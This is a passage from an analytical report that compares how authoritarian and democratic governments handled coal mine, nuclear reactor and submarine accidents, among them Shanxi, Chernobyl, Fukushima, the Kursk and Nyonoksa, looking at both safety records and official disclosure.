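Shutting a mine prevents most accidents there while it is closed. In 2002, when there were about 4.9 deaths per million tonnes, leaving 107 million tonnes in the ground would have prevented more than 500 deaths. At the official rate for 2021, it would prevent about five. The true number for 2026 is probably higher, since inspectors presumably closed worse mines than average and official figures miss some deaths. Still, mass closures prevent far fewer deaths now than they did twenty years ago, because most of the very dangerous mines have already gone. Any further benefit depends on what owners repair during the shutdown and whether anyone checks the mines after they reopen.

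The shutdown also raised the price of coal. By 11 September the benchmark price of power-station coal was more than 40 percent higher than a year before, according to Yicai Global's *Coal Prices Shoot up Following Supply Drop in Wake of Shanxi Mine* (2026). The government had blamed high prices for the accidents of 2023. Owners with hidden tunnels now earned more from every tonne they mined there, so the campaign increased the incentive for the illegal mining it was meant to suppress. It could still reduce illegal mining as long as inspections continued.

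By September, with winter coming and power stations needing coal, the government's priorities had begun to shift. Three national agencies, including the mine regulator, told coal provinces to stabilise supply. On 26 September the governor who had announced the campaign called for an all-out effort to reopen mines and reverse the fall in output, while keeping to the "bottom line" of safety, as Lianhe Zaobao's *Coal Output Down 100 Million Tonnes After Shanxi Mine Explosion* reported. East Money's *Shanxi's October Coal Output Rises 5% on the Month* (2026) says that 220 mines had completed repairs and returned to production by mid-November.

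No country can leave its mines shut indefinitely, and Shanxi requires each one to pass a safety check before it reopens. But the officials who carry out those checks now have leaders who want more coal. ET Net's *Shanxi Speeds Up Reopening of Coal Mines* (2026) explains that a mine that passes may produce up to a twelfth of its approved annual capacity each month until the end of December. The terms are lenient in that they also cover mines that had illegally exceeded their capacity earlier in 2026, provided that regulators have penalised them for it. Liushenyu's owner had also continued mining after paying its fines.

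## Chernobyl and other nuclear accidents

Severe reactor accidents are much rarer than mine accidents, so most of what we know about them comes from investigations. Investigators can reconstruct how one failure led to the next and find out who knew of the danger beforehand, but they can't learn from a single accident how common such failures are. They also search a plant's files much more thoroughly after an accident than anyone does otherwise, so we need to compare the ignored warnings at Chernobyl with those before accidents in democracies.

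### How the reactor exploded

The Chernobyl plant, in Soviet Ukraine, had four RBMK reactors, a Soviet design. In an RBMK, graphite slows down neutrons to keep the chain reaction going, and ordinary water carries away the heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons. When it boils, the steam absorbs fewer of them but the graphite still slows them down, so the reaction can speed up, producing more heat and steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient ("voids" are steam bubbles). In most other power reactors, water slows the neutrons instead of graphite, so boiling weakens the reaction.

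The effect of losing water depended on the fuel, according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), a report by advisers to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency. In a reactor with fresh fuel, losing all the water would weaken the reaction. In one with the usual mixture of new and used fuel, it would raise reactivity by four to five times *β*, the small fraction of neutrons that appear with a delay. Operators can control a reactor only because the reaction depends on these delayed neutrons. If reactivity rises by more than *β*, the reaction can grow without them, and power can multiply within a fraction of a second. The RBMK's design documents gave the void coefficient as negative.

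The control rods had a separate flaw. A length of graphite hung below the part of each rod that absorbed neutrons. When operators pulled a rod all the way up, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the rod came down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom, and since graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction there briefly sped up. An emergency shutdown could therefore begin by raising the power, and the rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

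On 25 April 1986 the staff prepared to test whether a turbine slowing down after a power cut could briefly keep the cooling pumps running. They had tried this a year earlier, but the power ran down too quickly, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*. This time the grid needed the plant's electricity, so they delayed the test and ran the reactor at half power until 11:10 p.m. As they then lowered the power, xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, built up in the core. At 12:28 a.m. the power suddenly fell to 30 megawatts of heat, about 1 percent of the maximum. The operators pulled out nearly all the control rods to revive the reaction. They went ahead with the test even though the power reached only 200 megawatts instead of the 700 they wanted.

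The test began at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April. As the turbine slowed, the pumps it powered slowed too, and more of the water turned to steam. About 36 seconds into the test, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, which lowered the control rods into the core. The power surged, and within seconds explosions threw off the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover and destroyed the building. The core had more than 1,600 fuel channels, but the enclosure around it could withstand the steam from only two of them bursting. The IAEA's advisers could not say for certain what started the surge, but thought the descending rods had probably contributed decisively.

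### From operator error to design

Soviet experts presented their account at a meeting in Vienna in August 1986. They disclosed the positive void coefficient but not the flaw in the control rods, and they attributed the accident to an unlikely combination of rule violations by the operators. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), which the Soviet experts helped prepare, largely accepted this explanation.

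In 1992, the IAEA withdrew several of the charges it had made against the operators in its 1986 report. No rule had banned running the reactor below 700 megawatts, although Soviet experts had said in Vienna that one did. The chief engineer had approved switching off the emergency cooling system. The operators had also blocked an automatic shutdown that, according to the 1986 report, would have saved the reactor. But their procedures required them to block it, and because of the control rods' design, the shutdown might only have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier.

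The operators did break the rule on how many rods had to stay in the core, but the computer that calculated the number was 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each result and had become unreliable that night. They also didn't know that removing rods made the effect of steam much stronger. The advisers still called some of their actions "most ill judged", above all the decision to change the test on the spot when the reactor was in a state nobody had planned for.

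Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, thought even this revision was wrong. In Nuclear Engineering International, he rejected its claim that the high flow of water had made the core unstable, and said he had written to the IAEA about the mistake in 1987. Dyatlov had gone to prison for his part in the accident, so he had an obvious interest in blaming the design, but the IAEA had already moved much closer to his view.

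The Soviet leadership had heard much of this before the Vienna meeting. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020), a collection of declassified documents, describes a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, on 3 July 1986. Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's investigation, told the meeting that RBMK reactors were "potentially dangerous" by design and called for an end to their construction. However, he still considered the operators' mistakes the key cause, according to the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session, July 3, 1986*. The Soviet account in Vienna was therefore not a complete invention, but it left out the fault in the rods, which the reactor's designers had known about for three years. Soviet experts acknowledged that fault only in 1987, after Western analysts had suggested it.

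### Warnings before 1986

The designers had at least two good opportunities to correct the RBMK. In 1975 an RBMK at Leningrad was damaged in an accident that some experts now consider a forerunner of Chernobyl. The IAEA's advisers found that the operators at Chernobyl never learned what had caused that accident. In 1983 engineers at Ignalina, in Soviet Lithuania, discovered that lowering the control rods could speed up the reaction. The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants and promised design changes but didn't make them. The designers' organisation also said it would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but never did. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

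Secrecy explains the failure to learn from Leningrad better than the failure to learn from Ignalina, because designers, operators and regulators received the news from Ignalina and did not act on it. The Soviet regulator was not independent and could not resist pressure to produce electricity. The authorities had approved the RBMK even though it violated many Soviet design standards. The IAEA's advisers argued that an independent safety review would surely have revealed the defects, but engineers had already found the most dangerous one. No Soviet authority was willing and able to stop the reactors until the designers had fixed it.

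Files from the KGB, the Soviet secret police, show that some warnings reached the Soviet leadership. The University of Maryland's *List of Reports about the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station* includes a February 1979 KGB report to the party's Central Committee about faults in the plant's construction. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine declassifies 190 more KGB documents on Chornobyl disaster* (2020), the KGB warned of problems with the reactor in 1984. The article also says that the files attribute eight of the accidents between 1971 and 1981 to operators and the others apparently to poor building materials. The KGB also helped to hide accidents. Rappler's *Unsealed Soviet archives reveal cover-ups Chernobyl plant before disaster* (2021) reported that after a release of radiation at the plant in 1982, the KGB took measures "to prevent panic and provocative rumors".

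These files complicate the theory that bad news doesn't reach the leaders of authoritarian states. The secret police gave Soviet leaders information that didn't pass through the ministries, but they didn't inform the operators, who needed to know about earlier accidents, or the public, who might have demanded repairs. We also shouldn't read too much into any one warning, because the KGB probably reported faults at many plants that never exploded, and the files come from Ukraine's security service, which has reason to emphasise Moscow's negligence.

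Scientists who spoke publicly had little more success. In *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl*, taken by his aide, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev recalled a 1979 debate about building nuclear plants in densely populated areas, after which "they gagged Academician Dollezhal". Nikolai Dollezhal had been right about where to put reactors, but he was also the RBMK's chief designer, and Shcherbina's commission blamed him for failing to make it safe.

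### What the government concealed

Soviet leaders were themselves misinformed at first. The plant's director reported that the reactor was undamaged, and the energy ministry told the Politburo that the fire was out and that nobody needed to evacuate Pripyat, the town of nearly 50,000 people beside the plant. The National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) includes a letter from the journalist Vladimir Gubarev, who wrote that radiation levels in Pripyat were known within an hour but local officials could do nothing without orders from Moscow. Buses evacuated residents on the afternoon of 27 April, about 36 hours after the explosion.

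Monitors in Sweden detected the fallout on 28 April, and the Soviet government first announced the accident publicly that evening. The Politburo had decided the same day to publish something, so it might have made an announcement even without the Swedish discovery. But the announcement was only a few sentences long and gave people no advice on protecting themselves. On 1 May the authorities held the usual parade in Kiev, with children marching, although the wind had carried fallout towards the city. Gorbachev first spoke about the accident on television on 14 May.

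On 8 May, with thousands of people in hospital, the health ministry also raised the permitted radiation exposure tenfold. The Russian newspaper Izvestia found that the purpose was to reduce the number of people who would need examination and treatment (Los Angeles Times, 1992). In August officials recommended mixing contaminated meat with ten times as much clean meat and selling the products around the country.

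Central power had advantages once the leadership understood the danger. According to Savranskaya, the army had sent 22,500 servicemen to the area by the end of 1986, and about 600,000 people worked on the clean-up over four years. But in October 1986 a group of these workers, known as liquidators, complained that they lacked warm clothes and doctors who understood radiation sickness. The Central Committee called their treatment "unacceptably heartless".

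### How many people died

Estimates of Chernobyl's death toll range from fewer than 50 to hundreds of thousands, mainly because they count different things. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that two people died on the first day and that the official toll had risen to 28 by July. Savranskaya's collection cites a 2005 United Nations study that attributed fewer than 50 deaths directly to radiation by then and projected 4,000 among liquidators and evacuees. Greenpeace put the total at 200,000 for 1990–2004 alone. In 2016 Ukraine's health ministry suggested that 20,000 liquidators were dying each year of Chernobyl-related illnesses.

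Most of the disputed deaths are from cancer. Because nobody can tell which cancers radiation caused, researchers estimate the number of deaths from radiation doses. The 240,000 liquidators who worked near the reactor in 1986 and 1987 received the highest exposures, averaging about 0.17 sieverts in 1986. A common assumption is that each sievert adds 5 percentage points to a person's risk of dying of cancer. On that assumption, about 2,000 extra deaths would be expected among the liquidators (240,000 × 0.17 × 0.05). Tens of thousands of them would die of cancer anyway, so 2,000 more deaths are hard to detect.

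The result also depends on how far from the reactor one counts. If 500 million people across Europe each received a dose of 0.0005 sieverts, the same formula would add 12,500 deaths, but scientists disagree about whether such small doses do any harm. The Ukrainian figure of 20,000 deaths a year probably includes many that had nothing to do with radiation. If all 600,000 liquidators were still alive, it would be about 3 percent of them, close to the normal death rate for Ukrainian men in their sixties.

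The clearest harm from concealment was to children's thyroid glands. Radioactive iodine from the reactor got into milk, and a warning in the first days could have stopped families from drinking it. About 160,000 children under seven lived in the area most contaminated with iodine, and 17 percent of them received thyroid doses above 100 rem, according to a Soviet prosecutor's figures in the National Security Archive's collection. Thousands of people exposed as children later developed thyroid cancer. Most survived because it is usually treatable.

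### Kyshtym and Windscale

In the autumn of 1957 the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear accidents within two weeks of each other, both at sites that made plutonium for weapons. On 29 September a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plant near Kyshtym, in the Urals, after its cooling system failed. The authorities moved about 10,000 people out of the contaminated area over the next two years, generally without telling them why. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, revealed the accident in a British magazine in 1976, but the Soviet government did not admit it until 1989.

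On 10 October 1957, workers found a fire in a reactor at Windscale, in north-west England. The public learned of it almost immediately, and within days the government had banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. But Prime Minister Harold Macmillan suppressed the official inquiry's full report because he feared it would damage nuclear cooperation with the United States. The version he published partly blamed the operators' judgement, much as the Soviet account of Chernobyl later did. The full report became public in 1988.

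After the accidents at Windscale and Kyshtym, the British and Soviet governments both put their weapons programmes ahead of the public's right to know, and both kept important facts secret for about 30 years. The British government did warn people about contaminated milk, though it had little choice because farmers had to pour the milk away. Around Chernobyl in 1986, a warning about milk would have done more good than any other. The Kyshtym explosion also released much more radioactivity than the Windscale fire, and Macmillan might have been tempted to hide more if the fire had been larger.

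### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 followed a similar incident at another plant, much as Chernobyl followed those at Leningrad and Ignalina. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and misleading instruments led the operators to cut the emergency water supply. The same type of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and the operators there had made the same mistake without serious damage. An engineer at the American company that had designed both reactors urged it to warn its customers, but here too the warning had not been passed on by the time of the accident.

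The aftermath of Three Mile Island was different, because a presidential commission published the story of the missed warning seven months after the accident. American plants introduced better simulators and new emergency instructions. According to the IAEA's 1992 report, the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island by 1986, including the need to train operators better and to study earlier incidents systematically. Soviet engineers could read about the American accident, so secrecy at home was not the only obstacle to learning.

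Fukushima, where three reactors melted down after an earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011, is the hardest case for the view that democracy keeps reactors safe. Engineers at the operator, TEPCO, calculated in 2008 that a tsunami more than 15 metres high could reach the plant, but the company put off building defences. TEPCO had admitted in 2002 to falsifying safety records for years, and the regulator had given it the name of the engineer who reported the falsification. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in July 2012 that the accident was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

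The Japanese authorities also concealed information during the crisis. TEPCO took two months to acknowledge the meltdowns, and in 2016 it admitted that its president had told staff to avoid the word. The government was slow to publish forecasts of where the fallout would go, so some families fled into its path. But the government ordered the first evacuations on the evening of the earthquake, and a day later it extended the order to everyone within 20 kilometres. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) counts at least 573 deaths from the evacuation.

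| Accident | First official announcement | Later disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym, 1957 | About 32 years | Documents released from 1989 |
| Windscale, 1957 | About a day | Full inquiry report after 30 years |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Same day | Commission's report after 7 months |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Nearly 3 days | Void coefficient after 4 months, rod flaw in 1987 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Same day | Meltdowns after 2 months, parliamentary report after 16 months |

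The democracies announced their accidents sooner in every case, but they were not always faster to disclose them fully. The Soviet Union under Gorbachev revealed the causes of Chernobyl much faster than Britain released its report on Windscale. Secrecy about weapons and Gorbachev's policy of greater openness may each explain part of that difference. Regime type alone can't explain how long disclosure takes, since the Soviet Union took 32 years to admit the Kyshtym accident and less than three days to admit Chernobyl.

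### Accidents per reactor-year

Wheatley and colleagues compiled the largest public dataset of accidents and incidents in the nuclear power industry, covering 216 events between 1952 and 2014. They found that events costing at least 20 million dollars became much less frequent after the 1960s and again after Chernobyl, levelling off at about 0.003 per reactor per year. Chernobyl and Fukushima account for 84 percent of the damage in the dataset, so one more disaster could overturn any comparison of average costs between democracies and authoritarian states.

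Cost is also a poor measure of harm. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015), an earlier version with 174 events, estimates the damage from Fukushima at $166 billion and from Chernobyl at $32 billion, although Chernobyl released more radiation. A rich country has more valuable property to lose, and a government that pays for thorough cleanup and compensation raises the recorded cost of its accident.

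For 1980 to 2014, the earlier version gives rates of 0.0074 costly events per reactor-year in North America, 0.0043 in Eastern Europe, 0.0035 in Asia and 0.0025 in Western Europe. Wheatley and colleagues relied partly on utility filings and English-language newspapers, which made them more likely to find American incidents, so these rates don't show that American reactors were the most dangerous. The Eastern European rate is based on only five events, and the communist governments there fell about ten years into the period.

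Severe accidents are much harder to miss. Commercial reactors worldwide have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, according to the IAEA's reactor statistics. Authoritarian states account for very roughly 2,500 of these, democracies for 17,000, and hybrid regimes for the rest. The split depends on how one classifies Russia and Ukraine in each year. Kyshtym and Windscale don't count here because neither was a commercial power plant.

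| | Authoritarian states | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate reactor-years | 2,500 | 17,000 |
| Severe accidents | 1 (Chernobyl) | 2 (Three Mile Island, Fukushima) |
| Accidents per 1,000 reactor-years | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 0.01 to 2.2 | 0.01 to 0.43 |

The authoritarian rate is about 3.4 times the democratic one, but three accidents are too few to show a real difference. If both groups had the same true rate, the chance that at least one of the three would happen in an authoritarian state would be 1 − (17,000/19,500)³, or about 34 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.06 to 65, so the data are consistent with authoritarian reactors being many times safer or many times more dangerous. If we count the three melted reactors at Fukushima separately, the ratio falls to 1.7.

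### China's nuclear record

China has run commercial reactors since the early 1990s and has reported no severe accident in roughly 700 reactor-years. By the calculation introduced at the start, this rules out only rates above 3/700, or about one accident in 230 reactor-years. At the world average rate of about one in 6,700, China would have had a 90 percent chance of no severe accidents so far. At ten times that rate, the chance would still have been 35 percent.

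There are better reasons to think that Chinese reactors are fairly safe. Most are recent, draw on foreign designs and have the strong containment buildings that Chernobyl lacked. After Fukushima, the government suspended approvals of new plants for more than a year while it inspected existing ones and revised its safety plans. The central government can also supervise reactors closely because they are few and prominent, unlike the thousands of small coal mines.

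Disclosure of smaller faults is less reassuring. In June 2021 CNN reported that Framatome, the French company that helped build the Taishan plant in southern China, had asked the American government for permission to provide technical help. Framatome said that China's regulator was raising the permitted level of radiation outside the plant to avoid shutting it down. The regulator denied this and said that about five of the reactor's more than 60,000 fuel rods were damaged. The operator shut the reactor down for repairs at the end of July. The fault was small, but the public learned of it through a foreign partner. Plants without such a partner may have had similar faults that nobody outside China heard about.

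### Was Chernobyl unavoidable?

Nygård and Dahl claim in an essay for PRIO that authoritarian government made the accident unavoidable, and several later writers have made similar arguments. Quillette's *Chernobyl Forty Years On* (2026) blames a political system that "punished criticism, concealed prior failures, and valued propaganda over safety". The evidence supports much of this. The Soviet Union had no independent regulator, hid the causes of the Leningrad accident from operators and built a reactor, the RBMK, that could not have received a licence elsewhere, according to the European Nuclear Society. The society represents the nuclear profession, which has an interest in treating Chernobyl as a purely Soviet problem, but its view is supported by the fact that the RBMK did not meet Soviet standards either.

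Other causes were not specific to authoritarian states. One was technical overconfidence, which the Carnegie Endowment lists along with poor information sharing and the suppression of contrary views. Three Mile Island and Fukushima also involved overconfidence. Chernobyl also required some bad luck. If the grid had not delayed the test, the reactor would have contained less xenon, the operators would have had less reason to pull out so many control rods, and the accident might not have happened that night.

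The Soviet system probably made a disaster of this kind considerably more likely and its effects on health worse, though we can't quantify either effect. But the accident was avoidable even under that system. After 1986 Soviet engineers added neutron absorbers to the cores, raised the fuel's enrichment, corrected the fault in the control rods and made the emergency shutdown faster. Reactors of this type have since run for decades without another such explosion. Most of this work happened while the Communist Party was still in power, and the same government could have ordered it in 1983, when engineers at Ignalina reported the fault.

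## Russian accidents after the Soviet Union: the Kursk and Nyonoksa

Post-Soviet Russia inherited the Soviet navy and nuclear industry, and its government moved from partial openness in 2000 to firm authoritarian rule by 2019. If regime type affects disclosure, Russian officials should have revealed less about the 2019 explosion at the Nyonoksa naval test range than about the sinking of the submarine Kursk in 2000. But both accidents were military, and democracies keep military secrets too, so we also need to look at submarines the United States lost.

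### The Kursk

On 12 August 2000 a practice torpedo exploded in the bow of the nuclear-powered submarine Kursk during Russia's first large naval exercise in more than ten years. The torpedo's fuel, concentrated hydrogen peroxide, had leaked. It breaks down into steam and oxygen when it touches certain metals, and gives off a lot of heat. The explosion started a fire, which set off several warheads about two minutes later. All 118 people aboard died, including 23 who reached a compartment in the stern and probably lived for at least six hours.

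RFE/RL (2002) reported that the fleet's commander, Admiral Vyacheslav Popov, was on a cruiser that recorded the explosions, but he did not order a search until nine hours later. The next day he told journalists that the exercise had been a success. The first public announcement came on 14 August. Officials claimed that the submarine had minor technical problems, that rescuers were in contact with the crew and that everyone was alive. Senior officers later blamed a collision with a foreign submarine.

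Several countries offered help, but President Vladimir Putin did not accept it until 17 August. His commanders had assured him that they had the situation under control, which fits the secrecy explanation's account of how subordinates behave. Norwegian divers opened the rear hatch on 21 August and found nobody alive. The delay probably caused no deaths, because the men in the stern had almost certainly died before any foreign rescuers could have arrived, although nobody knew that at the time.

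Russian journalists challenged the official story. When the navy refused to release the names of the crew, a newspaper reporter bought the list from an officer for 18,000 roubles. McFaul (2000), in *Kremlin Man Fails the Test*, credited the critical press and an angry public with forcing Putin to change course, and predicted that Putin would conclude that a free press was dangerous. The takeover of the television station NTV the following April fits that prediction, though the authorities had already arrested its owner two months before the Kursk sank. *Putin's Power Vertical Stretches Back to Kursk* (2010), an opinion article in The Moscow Times, claims that the disaster, more than any other event, led Putin to centralise power. But McFaul pointed out that Putin had been weakening the checks on the presidency before the disaster.

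The prosecutor-general's inquiry filled 133 volumes, and the government published a four-page summary in August 2002. According to the summary, the crew had no training with peroxide torpedoes, the officers who signed the order to use them had no authority to do so, and parts of the torpedo were years past their service life. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that the crew had regularly switched off the system for sending out an emergency beacon. Prosecutors nevertheless closed the criminal cases. They reportedly thought nobody should be held responsible, particularly since the top commanders had already lost their jobs (Kommersant, 2002), although one of those commanders, Popov, later became a senator.

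The danger of peroxide torpedoes had been known since 1955, when one exploded on the British submarine Sidon and killed 13 people. Britain abandoned the design, but the Soviet Union introduced such torpedoes in 1957. Sweden also kept using them, so the choice was not unique to authoritarian states, but these torpedoes made maintenance and training essential. *The Tragedy of the Kursk* (2004), a study of how far Soviet habits survived in Russian institutions, notes that investigators had found many of the same problems after a Soviet submarine sank in 1989.

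The navy learned something from the Kursk and withdrew the torpedoes. When a small Russian submarine became trapped off Kamchatka in August 2005, Russia asked for foreign help within about a day. A British underwater robot cut it free, and all seven men survived. The government responded faster than it had in 2000, even though Russia had become less free.

### Nyonoksa

The explosion at Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, happened on 8 August 2019. The defence ministry said that two people had died while testing a liquid-fuelled engine and that the explosion had released no radiation. Two days later Rosatom, the state nuclear company, said that five of its employees had died and that the test had involved "isotopic sources of fuel". According to *U.S. Reveals Assessment of Russian Explosion* (Bugos, 2019), two military personnel also reportedly died, which would make seven deaths.

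Officials in Severodvinsk, the nearest city, contradicted the ministry on the day of the accident. They posted a notice about raised radiation at 2:23 p.m. and removed it the next afternoon, according to The Barents Observer's *Severodvinsk authorities confirm mysterious brief radiation spike after missile* (2019). The city's website later told residents that a special commission had found no increase, the Carnegie Endowment reported. But on 13 August the Russian weather service confirmed that radiation had reached 4 to 16 times the normal level.

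The danger to the city was very small. TASS (2019), the state news agency, quoted the city's civil defence chief as saying that radiation reached 2 microsieverts per hour for about half an hour. That is a dose of 1 microsievert, roughly what an average person gets from natural sources in four hours. Norway's radiation authority also saw no risk to residents' health. An honest announcement would therefore have reassured residents, but the deleted notice and the denials sent people out to buy iodine.

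Secrecy was more dangerous at the hospital. Three injured men arrived at a civilian hospital in Arkhangelsk at about 4:30 p.m., naked and wrapped in plastic, and nobody told the staff that the men were radioactive. Gershkovich and Sauer (2019), in *Russian Doctors Say They Weren't Warned Patients Were Nuclear Accident Victims*, interviewed five staff members, who said that security agents had asked those who treated the men to sign non-disclosure agreements and had deleted the hospital's records of the incident. Three of them said tests had found radioactive caesium in a colleague's muscle. A radiation expert told the reporters that washing the patients thoroughly would have prevented this contamination.

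All five spoke anonymously and none had treated the patients, so the claims about the agreements and the records are second-hand. The failure to warn the hospital is better supported, because Meduza's *There's no danger. Get to work* (2019) confirmed it through its own sources. Three other casualties reportedly went to a different hospital, where staff wore protective suits. If so, someone in authority knew of the danger that afternoon and did not tell the doctors treating the other patients.

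Russia also stopped sending data from several of the stations it operates for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which monitors the air for signs of nuclear tests. The two nearest stations, Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting on 10 August, according to The Fiji Times. A simulation showed the plume reaching them that day and the next. Two more stations stopped on 13 August. Russian officials blamed network problems, and a deputy foreign minister said that sharing the data was voluntary. The timing suggests a deliberate shutdown, and Russia had a possible motive because the stations' filters could have revealed what kind of device had exploded, but nobody has proved that the shutdown was deliberate. By 20 August two stations in eastern Russia were working again and sending their missing data, according to The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After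 Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019).

In October DiNanno, an American official, told a United Nations committee that the explosion resulted from a nuclear reaction during the recovery of a nuclear-powered cruise missile (*General Debate Statement*, 2019). The missile had been on the seabed since a failed test early in 2018. DiNanno gave no evidence, and his speech was largely an attack on Russian and Chinese weapons policy. But Russia's weather service had already published readings of short-lived isotopes of barium and strontium, which a Norwegian nuclear expert took as proof that a reactor was involved. The Kremlin said in November that it would not publish the results of its investigation.

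### Other Russian accidents

Five weeks before the Nyonoksa explosion, a fire killed 14 sailors on the Losharik, a secret nuclear-powered submarine built for work on the deep seabed. The defence ministry announced the deaths the next day and soon published the men's names, an improvement on its treatment of the Kursk families. But it did not identify the submarine at first, and the Kremlin called the details a state secret.

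Officials were much more open about the August 2009 accident at the Sayano-Shushenskaya dam in Siberia than they had been about the Kursk, and they released information faster, even though Freedom House already rated Russia "not free". A turbine broke loose and flooded the machine hall, killing 75 people. Seven weeks later the industrial safety regulator published a detailed report that described worn-out bolts and a turbine that had been vibrating far beyond its limits, and named senior figures who shared responsibility. A court convicted seven managers and engineers in 2014. However, police also opened a libel case, later dropped, against a local journalist who had reported that trapped workers might still be alive.

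The ruthenium cloud of 2017 suggests that Russia hides some civilian accidents as well as military ones. That autumn, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission. Researchers used computer models to trace it to the southern Urals, where the Mayak plant reprocesses spent nuclear fuel. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* reports that the mixture of isotopes matched civilian fuel, and describes the release as probably the largest accidental one from civilian reprocessing. Russian authorities repeatedly denied that Mayak was involved, and no country has accepted responsibility.

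Mayak also does weapons work, so military secrecy may still have played a part. Either way, the cloud was easier to deny than the dam accident, which killed 75 people and wrecked a power station. The ruthenium was invisible, caused no known deaths and could be traced to its source only by calculation. As in the Chinese mines, the chance of being found out seems to have mattered as much as the kind of accident.

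### The Thresher and the Scorpion

The American submarine Thresher sank during a deep-diving test on 10 April 1963, killing 129 people. The navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, after which the reactor shut down and the crew could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface. During the submarine's last refit, inspectors had tested a sample of its pipe joints and found about 14 percent below standard, but the shipyard did not test the rest.

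The navy announced that evening that the submarine was missing, and Congress later published censored testimony about the loss. Most of the inquiry's records stayed secret for more than 50 years. James Bryant, a retired submarine captain, sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act, and in February 2020 a federal judge ordered the navy to start releasing them. The navy released the first batch that September.

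The American submarine Scorpion sank in the Atlantic in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The navy announced five days later that it was overdue. Navy investigators could not establish the cause but thought an accident with one of the submarine's own torpedoes was the most likely explanation. The United States did not reveal this until 1993, 25 years after the sinking, whereas Russia blamed a torpedo for the loss of the Kursk after two years.

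| Accident | First official announcement | Later disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Thresher, 1963 | Same day | Censored testimony after about 2 years, inquiry records from 2020 |
| Scorpion, 1968 | 5 days | Main findings of inquiry after 25 years |
| Kursk, 2000 | 2 days, with false claims | Four-page summary after 2 years |
| Sayano-Shushenskaya, 2009 | Same day | Detailed report after 7 weeks |
| Ruthenium cloud, 2017 | None | Local radiation readings after about 2 months |
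| Losharik, 2019 | 1 day | No inquiry report |
| Nyonoksa, 2019 | Same day, with false claims | Radiation readings within weeks, no inquiry report |

Military secrecy therefore explains much of what Russia withheld about the Kursk, but not the false claim that the crew were alive. The American and Russian courts also differed. Bryant's lawsuit forced the American navy to open its files, although very late. Boris Kuznetsov, a lawyer for many of the Kursk families, lost his appeals in Russia and left the country in 2007, after prosecutors accused him of revealing state secrets in another case.

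The American navy also made larger changes. Within months of losing the Thresher, it created SUBSAFE, a programme that requires documented checks on every part that keeps seawater out or helps a flooded submarine to surface. No submarine certified under the programme has sunk. The Scorpion had not received the programme's full set of repairs, partly because the navy wanted it back at sea. The navy did not have to publish the inquiry's records for SUBSAFE to work, so an organisation can learn from an accident while keeping most of the details secret, provided that the engineers who need them have access.

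Accidents have sunk six Soviet or Russian nuclear submarines and two American ones, not counting one that the Soviet navy sank deliberately. The two countries have built roughly similar numbers. If each accident had been equally likely to happen in either navy, there would be about a 14 percent chance of at least six of the eight being Soviet or Russian, so the totals alone are weak evidence that their safety record is worse. After 1968 the count is six to none, which would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening under the same assumption. Choosing that starting year after seeing the results exaggerates the difference, but it is also roughly when SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, began to take effect, and a real improvement in American safety is the most likely explanation. This doesn't show that democracy was the cause, because the American navy also had more money for maintenance.

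### Following one country over time

Comparing Russia at different times avoids some of the problems of comparing different countries, since much of the navy's equipment and many of its habits stayed the same. But the government's finances changed along with the regime. In 2000 Russia could not afford to maintain its rescue submarines, while in 2019 it was paying for experimental nuclear missiles. If the accident rate changed, we could not tell how much was due to politics and how much to money.

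The Russian government published a summary of the Kursk inquiry but nothing similar for the Losharik or Nyonoksa, which is consistent with the government disclosing less as it became more authoritarian. However, the two later accidents involved more closely guarded technology. The Kursk belonged to a known class of submarine, and foreign divers and a Dutch salvage company had worked on the wreck. Even a government as open as Russia's was in 2000 might have kept a new nuclear missile secret.

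There is less sign that official openness about large civilian accidents has narrowed. When an explosion at the Listvyazhnaya coal mine in Siberia killed 51 people in November 2021, officials announced it within hours, and the police soon arrested the mine's director and two state inspectors. The more important change may have been in who could challenge the official account. After the Kursk sank in 2000, a national television station and several newspapers challenged it from inside Russia. In 2019 much of the contradictory evidence about Nyonoksa still came from Russian doctors, local officials and the weather service, but the president had far less to fear from the national media. An accident with no foreign detectors nearby and no witnesses willing to talk would probably be missing from this sequence.

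## The 2015 Tianjin explosion and chemical accidents elsewhere

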